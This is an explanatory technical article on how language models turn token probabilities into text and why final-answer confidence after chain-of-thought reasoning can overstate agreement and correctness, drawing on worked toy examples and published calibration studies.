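# Token-level uncertainty, sampling randomness and the confidence of language model answers

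## How does a language model turn probabilities into text, and where does chance enter?

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In ordinary use, the software then picks one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. The same model can therefore word its reply differently when asked the same question twice, and sometimes give a different answer. Researchers who work on token-level uncertainty use these probabilities to study where in a text a different pick would have changed what followed, and how well a probability near 100% on a final answer predicts that the answer is right.

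A language model builds text from tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's holds 199,997, according to *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026). At every step, a model with that vocabulary gives a probability to every token in it, including tokens that would make no sense there.

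### From scores to a token

The raw output of a model at each step is a list of scores, one per token, which can be any numbers at all. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that everything comes out positive and adds up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ its probability. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

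In theory, a fixed calculation turns the text into probabilities, and chance enters only when a token is drawn from them. Each drawn token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so a single draw can change all later probabilities.

Some steps are wide open and others are nearly forced. Token entropy measures the difference:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 when two tokens split it equally, and 1.20 in the three-token example. The maximum for a vocabulary of 199,997 tokens is about 17.6 bits, when all of them are equally likely. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the candidate tokens before the draw, so it can be low even at a step where the software draws an unlikely token.

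Computing it exactly requires the full list of probabilities, which outsiders often don't have. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, one of the company's programming interfaces returns probabilities (as logarithms) for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so its users have to estimate the rest.

### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

Users rarely get the softmax probabilities as they stand. The usual adjustment is temperature, a number T by which the software divides every score before applying softmax:

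pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For the three-token example this gives:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.47 |

Lowering the temperature (T) concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and raising it makes the probabilities more even, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers the mathematics. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, provided there is no tie. As T grows without limit, the probabilities approach equal values. Between these limits, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single step.

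Another adjustment cuts off the unlikely tokens altogether. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that text drawn from the unmodified probabilities of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year, tended to drift into nonsense. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together make up a significant share of the probability. If the tail holds 2% of the probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens has more than a 98% chance of including at least one token from it.

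Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After either truncation, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With p set to 0.9, the three-token example loses its last token because the first two probabilities already add up to 0.910, and rescaling raises those two to 0.731 and 0.269. The argument for top-p is that no single k suits every step, because the number of reasonable continuations can range from one to hundreds.

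Temperature and truncation both change what a statement like "the model gives this answer 80%" refers to. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. The same is true of truncation, because a token outside the cut has a probability of exactly zero at that step and repeated sampling will never produce it there. A probability estimated from samples therefore describes the model together with its sampling settings.

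Greedy decoding skips the random draw and takes the most likely token at every step. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether a model knows the answer to a question, partly because it gives one reproducible output for each input. The procedure is deterministic as defined, but numerical details of real hardware and serving software can make two greedy runs differ.

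Another option is to keep the random draws but try to make them repeatable. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers with a routine that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. The same seed applied to the same probabilities therefore gives the same tokens. OpenAI accepts a seed on a best-effort basis, but it warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed" and now marks the setting as deprecated.

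How much control users have over sampling depends on the model. OpenAI's interface lists temperatures from 0 to 2 and a top-p setting, though support for these parameters can differ for newer reasoning models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 5, so users can't lower the temperature to get steadier answers.

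### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. The text that a model writes this way in a given run is its reasoning path. The software draws the tokens of the path as it draws any others, and the model then computes the probabilities of the answer from input that includes the path. Many more draws therefore precede the answer, and an early one can change the rest of the reasoning.

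The reader may never see the reasoning. Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, and Anthropic bills the reasoning tokens as output but leaves their text out of the response unless the developer asks for a summary. A one-line reply can therefore depend on a long series of random draws that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The probability of a token, a text and an answer

So far "probability" has meant the probability of the next token, given the question and everything written since. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, one factor for each token:

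P(text | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of less than one in a billion. It is this low only because the text could have been written in many other ways, so it doesn't indicate doubt about the content.

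Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a small language model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second is also 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 0, the second is also 0 with probability 0.99. Greedy decoding writes "1 1", which has a probability of 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. The most likely text is "0 0", which has a probability of 0.49 × 0.99, or about 0.49.

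In the same toy model, a lower temperature can mean more variety, contrary to common belief. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy of the two-token text slightly, from about 1.52 to 1.55 bits, because the first token becomes more likely to be 1, and after a 1 the second token is still close to a coin flip. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters for real models.

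Adding up the token entropies along a single text does not give the uncertainty of the whole generation process. Herbold and Lemmerich imagine a prompt after which the first token is "foo" with probability 0.49 and "bar" with probability 0.49. The entropies along a text that starts with "foo" cover every step after "foo" but leave out whatever would have happened after "bar". A complete account needs the whole tree of possible texts, which is far too large to compute, so researchers sample from it.

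Most users care about the answer and not the wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These are different texts with the same answer, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of an answer as the sum over all the texts that give it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(text | question), over every text that gives this answer

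If the three phrasings had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and no other text named Paris, the answer "Paris" would have a probability of 0.8, although no single phrasing would exceed 0.5. When the texts include reasoning, the sum covers all the reasoning paths the model might have written and is called the marginal answer probability. Because nobody can list all the texts, Nakkiran and colleagues generate several replies to each question, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears.

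### Agreement and correctness

If 90 out of 100 sampled answers are "Paris", we can call the model 90% confident in the sense that its possible answers largely agree with each other. This doesn't mean that "Paris" has a 90% chance of being right. Checking whether the model's answers are correct requires an answer key.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among all the questions where its leading answer has a probability of 70%, that answer is correct 70% of the time. Calibration is measured over a set of questions, so the term doesn't apply to a single answer, and a model can be calibrated on one set but not on another. Even a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities may not help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, as when it gives every answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time.

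Temperature can change the probability of a model's answer without changing whether the answer is correct. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, changing the temperature never changes which letter is most probable, so the accuracy of the most probable answers stays the same. However, the probability of the top letter can range from an even split among the options to almost 1. If the temperature is low enough, every sample gives the same letter, but that letter is no more likely to be correct.

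The usual reason for treating agreement as evidence, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes it, is that an uncertain model will give different answers on different samples, so a model that keeps giving the same one is probably not guessing. This reasoning holds to the extent that wrong answers vary between samples. It fails when the model has learned a false claim, because each new sample then draws on the same mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives examples from trivia questions, including a false claim about where the ambulance originated. For four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Sonnet model, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer. These counts are too small to estimate a rate, but even one case shows that a model can be consistent and wrong.

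### An example with two routes

A small invented case helps to keep these quantities apart. A model gets a question with two possible answers, X and Y. It reasons before it answers, and its opening step of reasoning takes either route A or route B. The route then shapes the answer:

| Route | Probability of the route | X after this route | Y after this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
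| B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In any one run, the model writes only one of the routes, so a reader of that run doesn't see the other. The probabilities in the table also can't show which of X and Y is correct.

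## What does the probability of the final answer measure?

In the two-route example, a run that takes route A usually ends with the model giving X a probability of 0.99. This is the final-answer confidence, the probability of the answer given the reasoning the model has written. It is accurate for route A, since a model that has written that route answers X 99 times out of 100. But a different first draw would have made the confidence 0.05, so it can't be the probability that the model answers X to this question.

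### One term of a sum

The model can reach X by either route, and its chance of answering X has to include both. With r standing for a reasoning path:

p(answer | question) = Σᵣ p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

This is the marginal answer probability again, written with the path separate from the answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) gives the same sum for models that reason in a separate block before they respond. This sum is the standard rule for adding probabilities over cases, so it holds for every model and every question, regardless of how good the reasoning is.

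For X, the sum is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.614. For Y, it is 0.386. The final-answer confidence of 0.99 is one factor in the first term. It leaves out the 0.6 probability that the model takes route A, and everything about route B.

If we fix on X in advance and look at its probability after the route, the average over many runs is exactly 0.614. Each single reading is either 0.99 or 0.05, so it is a very noisy measurement, but it isn't a biased one. The bias comes from the way people actually use the number. They look at the confidence in whichever answer the run happened to give:

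| Route | Answer given | Probability of such a run | Final-answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0.594 | 0.99 |
| A | Y | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| B | X | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| B | Y | 0.380 | 0.95 |

The average confidence in the given answer, weighted by how often each kind of run occurs, is 0.95. Yet two independent runs give the same answer only 53% of the time (0.614² + 0.386²), so a user who asked again would get a contradictory answer almost half the time. The model is right in 61% of runs if X is correct and in 39% if Y is correct.

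The gap between 0.95 and 0.53 equals the variance of each answer's probability across the paths, summed over the answers. Here the variance is 0.212 for X and the same for Y, or 0.424 in total. If both paths led to X with the same probability, the variance would be zero and the gap would disappear. The more the answer depends on the path, the more final-answer confidence overstates agreement between runs.

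### The part that the final number leaves out

Some methods use both factors. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, sample several reasoning paths for a question, usually six, and keep the one with the highest joint probability of path and answer. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p(r, answer | question) = log p(r | question) + log p(answer | question, r)

They call the first term reasoning confidence and the second answer confidence. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probability. For route A followed by X in the toy example, the terms are −0.51 and −0.01, so nearly all of the improbability comes from the route.

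In real models the imbalance is far greater. These are the average values that Leang and colleagues report on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems:

| Model | Answer confidence (correct / incorrect) | Reasoning confidence (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.41 / −1.47 | −39.87 / −53.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.37 / −2.68 | −18.64 / −30.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.38 / −1.82 | −61.92 / −95.85 |
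| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | −2.17 / −4.55 | −418.77 / −587.10 |

For the correct answers of Llama-3.1-70B, the answer term makes up about 1% of the total.

The −39.87 doesn't indicate serious doubt about the reasoning, because any exact wording of that length has a tiny probability. In a real model, "Route A" would be a huge set of texts that take the same approach in different words, and the 0.6 would be the sum of their probabilities. Reasoning confidence therefore partly measures length. Length can also be related to correctness. For a small reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled, wrong solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged 15,761 tokens and correct ones 5,651.

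Still, the path's probability can say a good deal about whether the answer is correct. Leang and colleagues split the MATH500 solutions of Llama-3.1-8B at the median of each term and counted how many were correct in each group:

| | High answer confidence | Low answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High reasoning confidence | 71.7% | 62.2% |
| Low reasoning confidence | 39.0% | 31.6% |

Going from low to high answer confidence adds 7 to 10 percentage points, while the same change in reasoning confidence adds more than 30. For this model, most of the useful signal was in the reasoning confidence, which the probability of the final answer does not show.

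That result doesn't hold for every model. For Qwen3-32B, and for all three models run with long reasoning, answer confidence separated correct from incorrect solutions better than reasoning confidence did. With long reasoning, correct and incorrect Qwen3-8B solutions differed by 0.56 standard deviations in answer confidence and by 0.30 in reasoning confidence. One plausible explanation is that random variation in wording over hundreds of tokens obscures any information the reasoning path's probability carries about correctness.

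Adding the two terms doesn't give the marginal either, because the score still describes one path. Suppose a model has one path to Y with probability 0.4 and three paths to X with probability 0.2 each, and every path makes its answer certain. The most probable path ends in Y, but X is the most probable answer because its three paths add up to 0.6.

Arzhantsev and colleagues base their argument on this difference. Some sampling methods favour complete texts that are already probable, for example by squaring each text's probability and rescaling. In the four-path case, this raises Y from 0.40 to 0.57 because X's probability is split among three derivations. Squaring and rescaling the marginal answer probabilities instead raises X from 0.60 to 0.69. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue for this second procedure because it adds together the probabilities of different derivations of the same answer,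 as they think it should.

### How the probability moves during generation

We can follow the probability of an answer through the whole text. Let Mₜ be the probability, after t tokens, that the finished text will answer X, so M₀ is the probability before the first token. In the toy example, M₀ is 0.614, the value after the route is 0.99 or 0.05, and the final value is 1 if the model answered X and 0 if it didn't.

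At any point, the model's next token w is one of the tokens in its vocabulary, and each would leave X with some probability. Adding up over these cases gives:

Mₜ = Σ_w p(w | text so far) × P(X | text so far, w)

The right-hand side is the expected value of Mₜ₊₁, so the expected next value always equals the present value. In the example, 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05 is again 0.614. A process with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), a paper on choosing among continuations, describes it as a model of a fair game, in which a gambler's expected holdings after the next round equal what the gambler holds now.

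A martingale can move a lot, but nobody can predict the direction from the text so far. An answer that starts with a probability of 5% will therefore be the final answer in 5% of runs, however the reasoning goes in between.

The property holds only if the software draws tokens from the same probabilities that define Mₜ. With temperature or truncation, the property still holds as long as the definition includes them. Greedy decoding breaks it. In the example, greedy decoding always takes route A, so the probability of X under sampling always rises from 0.614 to 0.99.

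In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) estimate the outcome distribution (the probabilities of the possible final answers) at each token of a base text by generating many continuations from there. When they choose the base text by greedy decoding, the resulting curve shows the probabilities along that one text. This text isn't a typical random run, so a steady rise along it wouldn't contradict the martingale property.

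### How much movement there has to be

The martingale property also fixes the average amount of movement. The natural measure is the sum of the squared changes from each token to the next. Since the expected change at each step is zero, the expected squared change simplifies:

E[(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ)²] = E[Mₜ₊₁²] − E[Mₜ²]

When we add this up over all T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

E[Σ (Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ)²] = E[M_T²] − M₀²

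The last value is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and its expected value is the starting probability p. The result is p − p², or p(1 − p).

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this equation to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally, and illustrates it with two coin tosses. The probability of two heads starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, so the sum of squared changes is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the sum is 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

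For X in the two-route example, the expected total is 0.614 × 0.386, or about 0.237. The choice of route contributes 0.212 of this, the same variance that explained the gap between confidence and agreement. The draw of the answer contributes the other 0.025. So about nine tenths of the movement happens before the model starts to answer, and the final-answer confidence reflects only the uncertainty that remains.

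The probability has to move whenever the outcome is uncertain at the start, but the equation doesn't determine how that movement is distributed across tokens. The same 0.237 could come almost entirely from one token, or from 200 tokens that each shift the probability up or down by about 3.4 percentage points. Finding out which pattern occurs takes experiments. Bigelow and colleagues report at least one sudden case, a trivia question from the HotpotQA set on which the outcome distribution collapsed at a single token.

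Two recent papers report that language models violate the martingale property, but their findings don't contradict the arithmetic above. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to rate how strongly a text expresses a belief before and after reasoning, and an expressed belief need not follow that arithmetic.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write a series of answers to the same question. With Llama-3.1-8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale result is about the probability of one fixed event, such as "the text will end with X", as the text grows. The third and fourth answers are separate events, so their probabilities can differ without contradicting that result.

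People's beliefs can fail to have this property. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters of geopolitical events moved their beliefs about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. The probability of a model's eventual answer has the property because of how the software draws tokens, however well informed the model is, so the property is not evidence that the model is rational.

### Why the last step is often nearly certain

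The theorem does not explain why final-answer confidence is so high, because it requires the process to reach 0 or 1 only once the answer is written. One token earlier, the process can have any value between them. For example, a model could write three pages of considerations on both sides and then draw X with a probability of 0.614. All of the variance, 0.237, would then come from the answer token, and the final-answer confidence would correctly show that the question was still open.

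Models are nearly certain of the final answer just before they give it because their reasoning has usually already stated the conclusion. If the model has already written "so the total is 42", putting 42 on the answer line is close to copying. According to Bigelow and colleagues, the last few tokens are nearly deterministic given the text before them, so uncertainty about an intermediate step doesn't show up in their probabilities.

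The measured probability of an answer therefore depends on where and how it is measured. Leang and colleagues append an instruction to output the final answer and score the answer under that instruction, rather than using its probability in the text the model originally wrote. Their average scores are far from certainty. A score of −0.41 corresponds to a probability of about 0.66, and the average for the correct solutions of Llama-3.1-8B is −4.21, or about 0.015. A model that has just derived the correct answer is unlikely to have only 1.5% confidence in it. The score covers one exact string in a new format, where "3/4" and "0.75" would compete, and it is set to −10 whenever the model gives no answer. Such scores can rank solutions, but they aren't comparable with the probability of the same answer in the original text.

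Leang and colleagues suggest that a high answer confidence measures "logical entailment", or how firmly the conclusion follows from the written reasoning. In support, they let one model write the reasoning and another, often much smaller, compute the answer confidence. The accuracy of the selected answers stayed about the same. If a different model can compute the answer confidence, it presumably reflects the text more than anything the first model knows. This reading is sensible, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. The reasoning term still came from the original model, and since that term is so much larger than the answer term, even a poor substitute for the answer term might have changed the selection little.

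They also trace answer confidence sentence by sentence. On 2024 AIME problems, confidence in Qwen3-8B's highest-scoring solutions rose from about −9.5 to about −0.5, which they take as a sign that each step makes progress. In the lowest-scoring solutions, it fluctuated between −5 and −7. Part of this pattern is a selection effect, because the score used to rank solutions includes the answer confidence at the end, so the top group contains solutions that ended high. Each curve also tracks confidence in the answer that its own run eventually gave.

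The toy example shows how strong the second effect can be. Over all runs, the probability of X stays at 0.614 on average, as the fair-game property requires. Among the runs that end in X, it rises from 0.614 to 0.96 on average as soon as the route is chosen. Whatever the outcome, the runs that reach it will seem in hindsight to have been heading there. Curves like those of Leang and colleagues measure what the model would answer if it had to stop immediately, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they call for the same caution.

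### Is the reasoning path evidence?

A random draw raised the probability from 0.614 to 0.99. The new figure is right as a forecast of what the model will write, but because the draw was random, it is less clear whether the model now has a better reason to hold that X is *true*.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to a small puzzle. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. As long as the model only observes the expert, it can correctly infer that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

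Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and a random draw picks box 1. The model then treats this choice as it would the expert's and predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1. If the draw had picked box 2, the model would have predicted box 2 with the same certainty. In both cases, the correct probability that the chosen box holds the prize is 1/2.

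Let θ be the location of the prize and a the chosen box. There are two ways to update on the choice:

After observing someone else's informed choice: p(θ | a) ∝ p(a | θ) × p(θ)

After making the choice oneself, blindly: p(θ | do(a)) = p(θ)

The factor p(a | θ) represents the evidence that the choice gives about the prize, so it belongs in the calculation only if the chooser knew θ. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the error of including it when the chooser did not. The "do" notation comes from the theory of causation and marks a value that someone set from outside, in this case by a random draw.

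They extend the argument to language models. The user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but a model that has learned to predict text treats both alike, as input. Bigelow and colleagues give a fitting example. A model asked who the British head of state is may write that the current year is 2021 and answer Queen Elizabeth, or write 2024 and answer King Charles. People who write down the current year usually know it, so in human text the year is excellent evidence for what follows. When the model draws the year at random, that year is no evidence of the actual date, yet the answer can be nearly certain either way.

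The error can compound over time. Ortega and colleagues simulate a game with five slot machines, where one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who picks the best machine in 60% of rounds. When the model treated its own past choices as observations, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three twenty-round games it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as actions and learned only from the payouts, it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three games. Three games are too few to measure how often this happens, but they illustrate the mechanism.

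There is also a good case that a model should be more confident in its final answer after reasoning than before it. Asked what 17 × 24 is, a model might at first spread its probability over several numbers. Then it writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the sum is 408. The question already contained all the information needed, but the model has now done the calculation, which justifies more confidence in 408. Arzhantsev and colleagues describe reasoning in this way, as "intermediate computation" that comes before the response. On this view, an average over reasoning paths that includes careless ones may understate how good a sound derivation is.

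The argument of Ortega and colleagues is compatible with this. The delusion they describe requires a hidden factor, something that the writers of the training text knew and the model doesn't. If there is no such factor, the model can condition on its own words without damage, and if the rest of the input is informative enough about the factor, the damage is small. Arithmetic questions have no hidden factor, but questions about today's date, a patient's unstated history or the intention behind an ambiguous request do.

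Most reasoning paths probably contain both calculations that follow from the earlier text and guesses that fill a gap but sound like knowledge. The model computes the next probabilities in the same way after either one, and the final-answer confidence is a single number that doesn't show how much of it rests on calculation and how much on guesswork. A calculation can also be wrong, and the model then conditions on the wrong result as if it were correct.

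What sets the two apart is how they behave under a different draw. A model that instead computes 17 × 25 and subtracts 17 also gets 408. A model that draws a different year gets a different monarch. So a low marginal answer probability next to a high final-answer confidence suggests that the path supplied something the question didn't settle. (The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can make the same mistake on every path.)

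The 2021 argument applies most directly to models trained only to predict other people's text. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model writes its own token during training and then learns from what the expert would have written at that point. In theory, a model trained this way would stop treating its own choices as evidence. Developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for correct results. This procedure is different, but it also exposes the model to the consequences of its own tokens, and it could teach a model to check a guess before building on it. The two-box puzzle can't show how much of the delusion remains after such training.

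## How far can the confidence a model reports at the end be trusted?

Final-answer confidence predicts well what the model will write, but users want to know whether the answer is correct. In recent tests, answer-token probabilities were often a poor guide to correctness, while confidence stated in words did better in some settings and worse in others.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four open-weight vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input. They ran each model with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The four datasets cover pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), questions about pictures that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), mathematics with figures (MathVista) and expert-level problems (MMMU-Pro-Vision).

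Their calibration measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90% each and 70 are right, the error is 0.20. These are the errors for the probability of the answer tokens, first without reasoning and then with it:

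| Model | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.301 → 0.161 | 0.349 → 0.410 | 0.581 → 0.682 | 0.397 → 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.214 → 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.150 → 0.136 | 0.213 → 0.358 | 0.431 → 0.410 | 0.174 → 0.182 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.090 → 0.241 | 0.061 → 0.194 | 0.168 → 0.468 | 0.047 → 0.200 |

Reasoning made calibration worse in 13 of the 16 cases. InternVL3-9B was close to calibrated on MathVista without reasoning but poorly calibrated with it, although its accuracy hardly changed (63.7% and 62.6%).

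A model's calibration error can fall even as its confidence rises. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B from 42.9% to 56.7%, but the calibration error fell by only 0.02. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from about 86% to about 98%.

Welch and colleagues measured confidence by drawing ten answers per question and taking the share that matched the most common answer. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in all 16 cases. Its average error fell from 0.34 to 0.24, which is still large, while the average error of the token probabilities rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

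Reasoning also made it harder to use the model's confidence to find its mistakes. Welch and colleagues measure this with a ratio that is 1 if sorting by confidence puts every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0 if the order is no better than random. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the ratio was 0.432 without reasoning and 0.219 with it. For a version of the model trained to reason, it was 0.011. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% to 80.3% over the same three conditions, so the most accurate version had answer probabilities that were almost useless for spotting its errors.

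Welch and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning usually having already stated the answer. To test this explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B had named its answer while reasoning, blanked out every mention of the answer, and recomputed its probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

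So on these questions, most of the damage came from earlier mentions of the answer. On MathVista, the same treatment raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. A derivation can determine a result without stating it, and blanking out parts of a calculation may also do damage.

Longer reasoning by itself isn't the cause. Among the models that reasoned, longer texts went with lower confidence, probably because harder questions take more text.

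Welch and colleagues also followed the probability of the model's eventual answer through its reasoning on MathVista. It rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The rise alone could come from selecting the answer to follow after the model had finished, so the similarity between right and wrong answers is more informative. If both gain the same amount of confidence, the gain can't help to tell them apart.

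### Asking the same model again

In a further test, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about and answered 200 randomly chosen MathVista questions, then repeated this for several rounds in the same conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the input. The log probabilities of its answers were clearly below zero in the first round, but after one round they were close to zero, which means near-certainty.

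This shows that a model's own earlier reasoning and answer can be enough to make it almost certain of an answer, since the question and image hadn't changed and nobody had confirmed anything. The test doesn't show how much of the confidence in an ordinary first answer arises this way, because the model then has no finished answer to repeat.

The test also can't rule out that some of the added confidence was deserved. Welch and colleagues state that the model wasn't becoming more accurate, but they don't report its accuracy for each round. They also didn't plant a different answer in the conversation to see whether the model would repeat it, so the test can't show whether the model copied its earlier answer or checked it and agreed. They call it a toy experiment, which seems fair.

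### Good for ranking, wrong as a percentage

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) worked mainly with PaLM-2 Large, a Google model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They gave it questions without asking it to reason. For each question, they took the ten most likely first tokens and continued from each by greedy decoding, producing ten paths.

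They then scored every path by its confidence in the answer, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each answer token, averaged over the answer.

One question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. The greedy path gave $60 immediately, with a margin of 0.029. Another path worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64, with a margin of 0.994. A majority vote over the paths would have picked the wrong answer, because most of them gave $60.

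Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The path with the highest margin contained written-out reasoning, correct or not, in 88% of cases. The answers chosen this way were right on 72% of the questions, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for the path with the highest overall probability.

The margin worked well because it mostly separated paths that did the calculation from paths that gave a number without calculating. For models that always reason before answering, the margin would have to separate sound from unsound reasoning, which is harder.

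Confidence can rank answers correctly and still be badly wrong as a percentage. Suppose a model gives two correct answers confidences of 99.9% and 99.8%, and two wrong answers 97% and 96%. Sorting by confidence puts both correct answers first, and a user who discards everything below 98% keeps only those two. But the confidences are poorly calibrated, because they average about 98% and only half the answers are correct.

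Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) later found almost exactly this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to reason before answering, then measured the average probability of its answer tokens on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs.

A common measure of how well confidence ranks answers is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The answer-token probability scored 0.72, the best of the methods Damani and colleagues compared, but its calibration error was 0.36. Since 63% of the answers were correct, which is consistent with an average confidence of about 99%, the useful information was presumably in small differences between probabilities near 1.

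On mathematics problems, the same measure ranked answers hardly better than chance, at 0.52, so a measure that ranks answers well on one kind of question may not do so on another.

If a model's confidence scores usually rank correct answers above wrong ones, their values can be corrected. Platt scaling, which Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) use in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, uses questions with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help if they rank answers poorly. A curve fitted to trivia questions may also be wrong for mathematics.

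### Confidence stated in words

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. The reply, called verbalised confidence, is text such as "90%", and the software samples its tokens like any others. The stated figure therefore doesn't have to match the probability of the answer tokens.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured both in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate step, each model was given its own answer and rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

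The models' stated confidence was worse than the token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when Kumaran and colleagues later allowed the models to decline a question, the stated confidence helped predict when they would decline, even after accounting for the token probability. The two measures therefore overlap only partly.

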